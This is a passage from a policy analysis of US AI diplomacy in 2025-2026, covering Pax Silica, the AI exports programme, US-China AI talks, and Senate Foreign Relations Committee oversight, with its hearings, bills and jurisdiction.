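The most ambitious project is in the Philippines, where the government has agreed to a manufacturing and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The site would cover about 3,000 football fields, and the government estimates it would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organizations have formed a network against it and that tens of thousands of people have protested. Farmers, students and activists fear for local water and electricity supplies, and say the hub could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Washington wants partners that aren't vulnerable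 to Chinese pressure, but partner governments also need their own voters' support, which a supply-chain agreement does little to secure.

### Pax Silica and the exports programme

Pax Silica is easy to confuse with the exports programme, since both promote American AI among friendly countries. Companies apply to Commerce under the exports programme for help in selling finished AI systems, whereas Pax Silica involves agreements between governments and State, mainly about the minerals, factories, energy and transport that AI depends on. Pax Silica can pay for projects with foreign aid, while a package designated under the exports programme gets priority access to lenders.

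Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a country American chips, because Commerce still controls the licences. Singapore is a founding member and endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, Commerce announced the remote-access rule, which treats Singapore as a diversion risk. Qatar also endorsed the declaration, but it got its chips through a separate agreement with Commerce. Commerce may well be right about Singapore, since dishonest traders can operate in a friendly country. Still, a diplomat trying to recruit the next member would have trouble explaining what "trusted partner" means.

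### Two meanings of AI diplomacy

Most of this work is AI diplomacy, meaning persuading other countries to adopt American technology. In August 2025, for example, Michael Kratsios told a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers that "American AI is open for business" and that the administration was ready to make deals (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

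The phrase can also mean negotiating limits on AI with other governments, as states do over weapons. The two kinds of work need different skills and often different partners. Selling AI involves talking to friendly buyers, but an agreement on dangerous uses of AI is worth little without China, the main rival.

The administration has mostly opposed broad agreements of the second kind. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. In September 2025, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. By summer 2026, Washington was sending fairly junior representatives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China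 divide* reports that the United States took part in a UN meeting at working level, where White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 lets other countries sign on to this position. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The United States did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France, Canada and four other countries signed with ten companies in November 2026.

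The administration worries that rules written too early may slow useful products, and that much of the harm would fall on the country with the leading companies. It also worries that a large international body gives authoritarian governments a say in the rules. Some governments probably sympathize with these concerns. Brookings notes that governments were the only stakeholder group to rank capacity-building as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first.

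This is a decent case against giving a UN agency power over AI, but a much weaker one against a narrow agreement between two governments, each of which can refuse terms it dislikes. Democrats in Congress asked for that kind of agreement in September.

### The September letters and the talks with China

On 18 September 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) summarizes, asked the administration to seek four things from Beijing:

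- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety
- a permanent channel for AI emergencies and reports of anomalous events
- measures against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI risks

They argued that someone could use a model trained in one country to cause harm in another, for instance by creating a deadly pathogen or attacking critical infrastructure, so domestic rules can't deal with the whole danger.

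The Senate letter followed on 23 September, one day before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. They also wanted technical means of verifying that each side complied. Verification may be the hardest of these requests to meet, because a government can train a model in a data centre that looks like any other.

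The meeting produced part of what the House letter asked for. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. But according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The announced results included no red lines, limits on proliferation or means of verification. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

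The talks went further in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves the agreement's scope uncertain. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version but might comply with the second.

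The administration negotiates about AI's dangers despite its hostility to global governance. But the Treasury Secretary worked on the incident channel before the September summit and has been the main public voice on the talks since. The State Department's most visible AI diplomacy has been about supply chains and adoption.

### Who does the work abroad

In July 2025, less than two weeks before the AI Action Plan came out, State dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the United States as part of a reorganization. The reorganization also moved the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic affairs. This could help coordination, since the same under secretary now oversees the department's digital diplomats and Pax Silica. But an official whose main job is to build markets and supply chains now supervises people who might otherwise argue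 for limits. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as cited by Legis1, the administration also eliminated platforms that had supported American trade and investment in Africa when it dismantled the US Agency for International Development.

Commerce is also short of staff. Its Foreign Commercial Service, which helps American companies sell abroad and leads the exports programme overseas, has about 200 staff and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Two House Foreign Affairs subcommittees examined this shortage on 14 July 2026, in a hearing on how State and Commerce divide commercial diplomacy. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports concerns at the hearing about staff numbers and unclear responsibilities.

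David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who heads the service, replied that its offices cover about 95 per cent of the world's economic output. He also said that the exports programme had drawn about three times as many applications as officials had expected. Caleb Orr, State's Assistant Secretary for Economic, Energy and Business Affairs, said his department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 2025. Commerce's figure was $428 billion of deals that clients verified in 2025. The two totals cover different periods and may count some of the same deals, so they are weak evidence of which department is better at the job.

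Fogel's 95 per cent is a good answer if the aim is to sell as much as possible, since most customers are in large economies, but not if the aim is to reach the small and poor countries where government help could matter most, because together they account for very little of the world's output. Commerce planned from the start to use State's staff as well as its own. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted when the programme launched that ambassadors and foreign service officers would also promote American AI. At the two-thirds of posts without a Commerce officer, they would presumably have to do most of the selling, alongside their other work.

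## What the Foreign Relations Committee can oversee, and what it has done

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee oversees the State Department and can press it to change how it works. The committee's chair can call hearings and demand documents. If an official won't cooperate, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over papers. The committee also examines the President's nominees for ambassador and senior State Department posts, considers treaties before the full Senate votes on them, and publishes reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026) lists most of these powers.

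The committee also writes State Department authorization bills. These can create a bureau, give it a duty or require a report, while separate spending bills supply the money. At a hearing in 2023, James Risch, the Idaho Republican who now chairs the committee, reminded a witness that Congress had established the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy partly to work with allies on technology standards. The committee could use another authorization bill to set a deadline for the unified strategy that the State Department must produce under Executive Order 14320.

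Letters take less effort, and any senator can send one. In autumn 2025 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who isn't on the committee, wrote about chips smuggled through Malaysia to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department controls the export licences. According to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025), he asked the department to work with the Malaysian government and suggested helping its officials screen foreign investors. He sent these requests to Commerce even though they seem like work for diplomats.

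The treaty power has mattered little so far, because the administration has made its AI commitments through declarations and deals. In September 2026, 17 senators requested a formal agreement with China on AI guardrails. Such an agreement would come before the committee only if Trump chose to submit it as a treaty.

### Which committee oversees what

Senate Rule XXV, which divides subjects among the committees, places most of the third pillar outside Foreign Relations. The Banking Committee is responsible for export controls and "export and foreign trade promotion". The Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation has technology policy and technical standards. Foreign Relations has the diplomatic service, foreign assistance, treaties, the United Nations and relations with other countries in general. The table applies this division to the work described so far.

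| Work | Agency | Main Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences and the remote-access rule | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in Commerce | Banking |
| Exports programme | International Trade Administration, in Commerce | Banking |
| AI standards and model evaluations | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in Commerce | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Export loans and guarantees | Export-Import Bank | Banking |
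| Investments and political risk insurance | International Development Finance Corporation | Foreign Relations |
| Pax Silica, EDAG and talks in UN bodies | State | Foreign Relations |

The committees' jurisdictions overlap. Foreign Relations also handles measures to "foster commercial intercourse with foreign nations" and reviews international economic policy where it bears on foreign policy, so it has a good claim to ask about a programme meant to spread American influence. But other committees have a stronger claim, and they have held hearings. A Commerce subcommittee held one on the whole Action Plan on 10 September 2025, according to the transcript in the full committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Feith gave his June 2026 testimony on chip controls to the Banking Committee. The US-China Business Council's *119th Congress*, a guide for companies, covers five Senate committees that deal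 with China.

Suppose Commerce designates a consortium that wants to build a data centre in Indonesia with a local owner, and a year later nothing has happened. The cause might be a licensing delay at BIS, caution at the Export-Import Bank or an embassy that took no interest. Neither the Foreign Relations Committee nor the Banking Committee would easily see the whole problem. Foreign Relations can question the Secretary of State about the embassy and EDAG, but he can fairly answer that Commerce handles the licence, and the Secretary of Commerce can tell the Banking Committee that State handles diplomacy.

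This is less of a problem in the House, because its Foreign Affairs Committee handles both export controls and diplomacy. The committee heard from the head of BIS about the bureau's budget in June 2025, and two of its subcommittees questioned State and Commerce officials together in July 2026.

### The 2023 hearing

The full Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on AI on 15 November 2023, when Democrats had the majority. Its chairman, Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, wanted the State Department to lead global efforts on AI governance, which he said "cannot be left to generals without diplomats". Risch, then the senior Republican, wanted America and its allies to set the standards for AI and to identify sensitive technologies that China would try to steal. The two opening statements were similar enough that Cardin joked about combining their staffs.

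Nathaniel Fick, who ran the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, told senators that the G7 had just released a code of conduct for AI developers that drew heavily on commitments by American companies. He also described $15 million of American support for using AI in poorer countries, which had attracted several times as much private money, according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). American diplomats were promoting codes of conduct at the time, but less than two years later the Action Plan criticized vague ones.

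### The subcommittee hearing of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 the committee's East Asia subcommittee took up AI competition with China. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, chaired the hearing. Chris Coons of Delaware was the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) names four witnesses, all from outside government:

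- Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies
- Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic
- Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University
- James Mulvenon of the firm Pamir Consulting

Ricketts argued that American leadership in AI benefits the free world, while China would use its own leadership to spread authoritarian values. He called it "essential" to deny Beijing advanced chips, the news site MeriTalk reported. Coons agreed, citing testimony by the Secretary of Commerce that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, against more than 10 million for America and its allies. In his full remarks, published by his office as *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, he also proposed that the most powerful supercomputers be built by American companies on American soil, and that the United States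 "export the full AI stack to our allies and partners".

All four witnesses wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Mulvenon (2025) gave the military reason in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He wrote that the Chinese armed forces are building their command systems around AI, and already design American technology into those systems because it works better and uses less power than Chinese technology. He also rejected the hope that China might become "addicted" to American technology if it could buy enough. He argued that Beijing treats foreign suppliers as temporary and will replace Nvidia with Huawei as soon as it can.

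The best evidence that China pursues technological self-sufficiency even without American export controls came from Allen, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to the company, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its operations, with more than 800 people working on it full time. China also came to dominate solar cells, where America had no export controls. Allen concedes that controls made Chinese leaders want self-sufficiency more, but he doubts that this sped up progress much, since progress in each part of the chip industry seems to depend mostly on how hard the technology is.

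Allen imagines the United States selling China as many nuclear submarines as China wants. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. He admits the example is extreme. It works well against the idea that sales would persuade China to give up making chips, but less well against the argument that American companies need Chinese revenue for research. Allen answers that argument by saying that when China can't buy advanced chipmaking tools, factories elsewhere buy them instead. An executive of ASML, the Dutch lithography company, told investors in 2024 that his firm forecasts its sales from world demand, not Chinese demand.

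Miller was the least alarmed about chips. His written testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), put China's capacity to make advanced chips in 2026 and 2027 at less than five per cent of the West's. He worried more about electricity, where China has a large advantage, and about talent. By one 2023 estimate, about 40 per cent of the top AI researchers from China worked in the United States, but Miller thinks fewer are coming now. He also saw no evidence that smuggling was large enough to affect the strategic balance. The smuggling estimates that Feith cited six months later make that judgment look doubtful.

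The witnesses were more critical of the controls on chipmaking equipment. Allen told the senators that equipment was the biggest challenge to sustaining the controls, because China can design decent chips but can't manufacture them without foreign tools. Miller also saw "real gaps" in the equipment controls. Chhabra wanted to bring Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese rules into line with America's and stop Chinese factories from getting parts and servicing for the machines they already own. Much of that would be work for the State Department, which has to persuade the allies.

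The panel included no chipmaker or government official, so the witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a broader panel. Nvidia, for example, would presumably have defended its sales to China.

### What the hearing said about exports to allies

Coons had endorsed selling the full stack to friendly countries, and Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave the most detailed account of how to do it. He praised the administration for promoting American AI abroad, but insisted that the whole stack be American, from chips and data centres to models and applications. He warned against filling China's overseas data centres with American chips, and against letting Chinese platforms use the best American models to win customers. He argued that either would give Chinese companies time to fix their weaknesses, as he believes happened with 5G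 networks.

Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in packages that must include American ones. It had also given up some business for the policy Chhabra was recommending when, in September 2025, it barred majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world from using its models. Dean Ball had the same worry about mixed stacks when he drafted the executive order.

Chhabra also proposed that the United States and its allies write voluntary standards for trusted AI. As a first step, developers would test their models before release and publish the results. He expected this to make allied customers prefer American models, since leading Chinese laboratories rarely publish such tests. The proposal resembles the Clean Network, a State Department campaign from Trump's first term to promote telecommunications equipment that America and its allies could trust. Writing the AI standards would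 suit the Foreign Relations Committee better than most AI ideas, because the main work would be negotiating with friendly governments.

Miller defended selling chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with security controls, arguing that the sales make those countries less likely to build on Chinese chips. His argument is reasonable, but he also said there was little evidence of any country doing so. The sales may therefore have prevented something that was unlikely to happen soon.

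The senators' agreement about China did not bind the President. Chhabra had warned against selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but later that month the administration approved H200 exports. He had also wanted limits on Chinese companies' remote access to both chips and models, and BIS's rule of November 2026 addressed remote access to chips.

Eight days after the subcommittee hearing, the full committee discussed China's nuclear forces. The Morung Express' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* reported that witnesses described a move towards command systems that use AI. This topic is closer to arms control than to exports, though it bears on Trump's later talks with Xi.

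### Rubio and the nominees

At a 2026 committee hearing on the State Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027, Ricketts asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether controls on chipmaking equipment were critical to keeping America's lead over China. Rubio agreed. According to PBS News' *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*, he added that the lead was "not irreversible" and that America also wanted to lead on the standards for using AI. He also said that AI would eliminate some jobs and that the resulting pressure could destabilize societies in many countries.

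Rubio's agreement committed him to very little. The harder question is what the State Department is doing to align Dutch and Japanese rules with U.S. rules. According to Feith, nobody had managed this by June.

Senators can also question officials at confirmation hearings, usually before the officials start the job. In 2025, the committee considered Caleb Orr's nomination as Assistant Secretary of State for economic affairs. According to a transcript on Dailymotion, Risch told Orr that his job would be to spread a message of free markets and help other countries prosper in ways that also benefit America. Risch did not mention AI in that description. Orr spoke of his years working for Rubio in the Senate on the economic challenge from China and on bringing supply chains home. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, also holds a post that requires Senate confirmation.

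These hearings also matter for the exports programme because every new ambassador comes before the committee, and ambassadors are supposed to help sell American AI. A senator could ask each one how the embassy will choose between competing American packages, or what it will do if the host government prefers a Chinese model.

### Bills by committee members

At the December hearing, Ricketts and Coons announced the SAFE Chips Act. It would write the limits then in force on chip sales to China into law for 30 months, so the administration could not loosen them without going back to Congress. The bill evidently had not become law by May 2026, when Commerce granted licences for H200 sales.

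Ricketts also has a bill on equipment, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It aims to keep America and its partners from selling adversaries the critical chipmaking tools they can't build themselves, according to his office's *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*. Both bills concern export controls, which Rule XXV assigns to the Banking Committee. Foreign Relations can publicize such a bill and supply sponsors, but it can't normally send the bill to the Senate floor by itself.

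In May 2026 Coons and Ricketts tried a resolution instead. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) presented it as a response to Trump's willingness to make major concessions to China when Beijing wanted looser chip controls. Four other committee members co-sponsored it: Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Tim Kaine, and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis. The text on congress.wiki (2026), which appears to be the resolution's, calls for "strengthening export controls and closing loopholes". The resolution only expresses the sense of the Senate, so the administration could ignore it even if it passed unanimously.

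Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill that would most directly involve State, the China AI Power Report Act, in August 2026 as part of a package of four bills. Neither senator is listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Committee Membership*. The act would require State and Commerce to report every year for three years on China's chips, data centres and models, and on its attempts to evade American controls. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 47 to 0 in January. Another bill in the package would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time. The reports would give Foreign Relations better information about China, but not about how well America's own exports programme was doing.

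### Oversight of the exports programme

These hearings did little to oversee the exports programme. On 2 December 2025 the programme was six weeks old, Commerce had not yet published its rules for consortia, and none of the witnesses that day worked on the programme. Coons, Chhabra and Miller discussed whether selling AI to allies was a good idea, and mostly agreed that it was. Rubio could have answered for State's part in the programme, but the accounts of his exchange with Ricketts from PBS News and the senator's office mention neither EDAG nor the unified strategy.

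That doesn't prove nobody on the committee has asked. Senators often send officials written questions after a hearing, and the answers can take a long time to appear. The printed record of the November 2023 hearing, which includes Fick's written replies to Cardin, Coons and Brian Schatz, came out in 2024. Committee staff can also get private briefings. The committee has had less than three weeks to ask about any of the designated packages.

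State's duties under the order predate that and don't depend on a contract. Rubio could not pass questions about them to Commerce. The committee could ask him today when he last convened EDAG, who is writing the unified strategy, and which of State's offices will decide how much diplomatic help each package gets.

### The new majority in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take over in January. Coons should become chairman of Foreign Relations, because Shaheen, the current ranking member, did not run for re-election. He will have issues other than AI to oversee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) describes Democrats preparing to challenge Trump over the war on Iran, his defence budget and his support for Ukraine. Coons promised after the election that Congress would find out who had helped to cut off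 Ukraine's means of defending itself.

Still, few senators have worked more visibly on AI and China within the committee than Coons. He supports exporting the full AI stack, so he will probably press the administration to do it better and oppose the administration mainly over chips for China. A chairman decides which hearings to hold, and could put the State Department's missing strategy on the agenda simply by scheduling one.

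The committee may need a subpoena to make an unwilling official cooperate. Most Senate committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote before they issue one, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, and each committee can change its rules in January. Democrats will also be able to hold up nominees until they get answers, which may work faster than a subpoena when the State Department badly wants an ambassador in place.

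Legislation will remain difficult because Democrats will not have enough votes to override a veto. A law like the SAFE Chips Act would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Coons will face the same limits under Rule XXV as Risch does now. Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter on AI diplomacy with China and will chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, will have broader oversight powers, because he can question BIS about a chip licence and the State Department about the country it is for.
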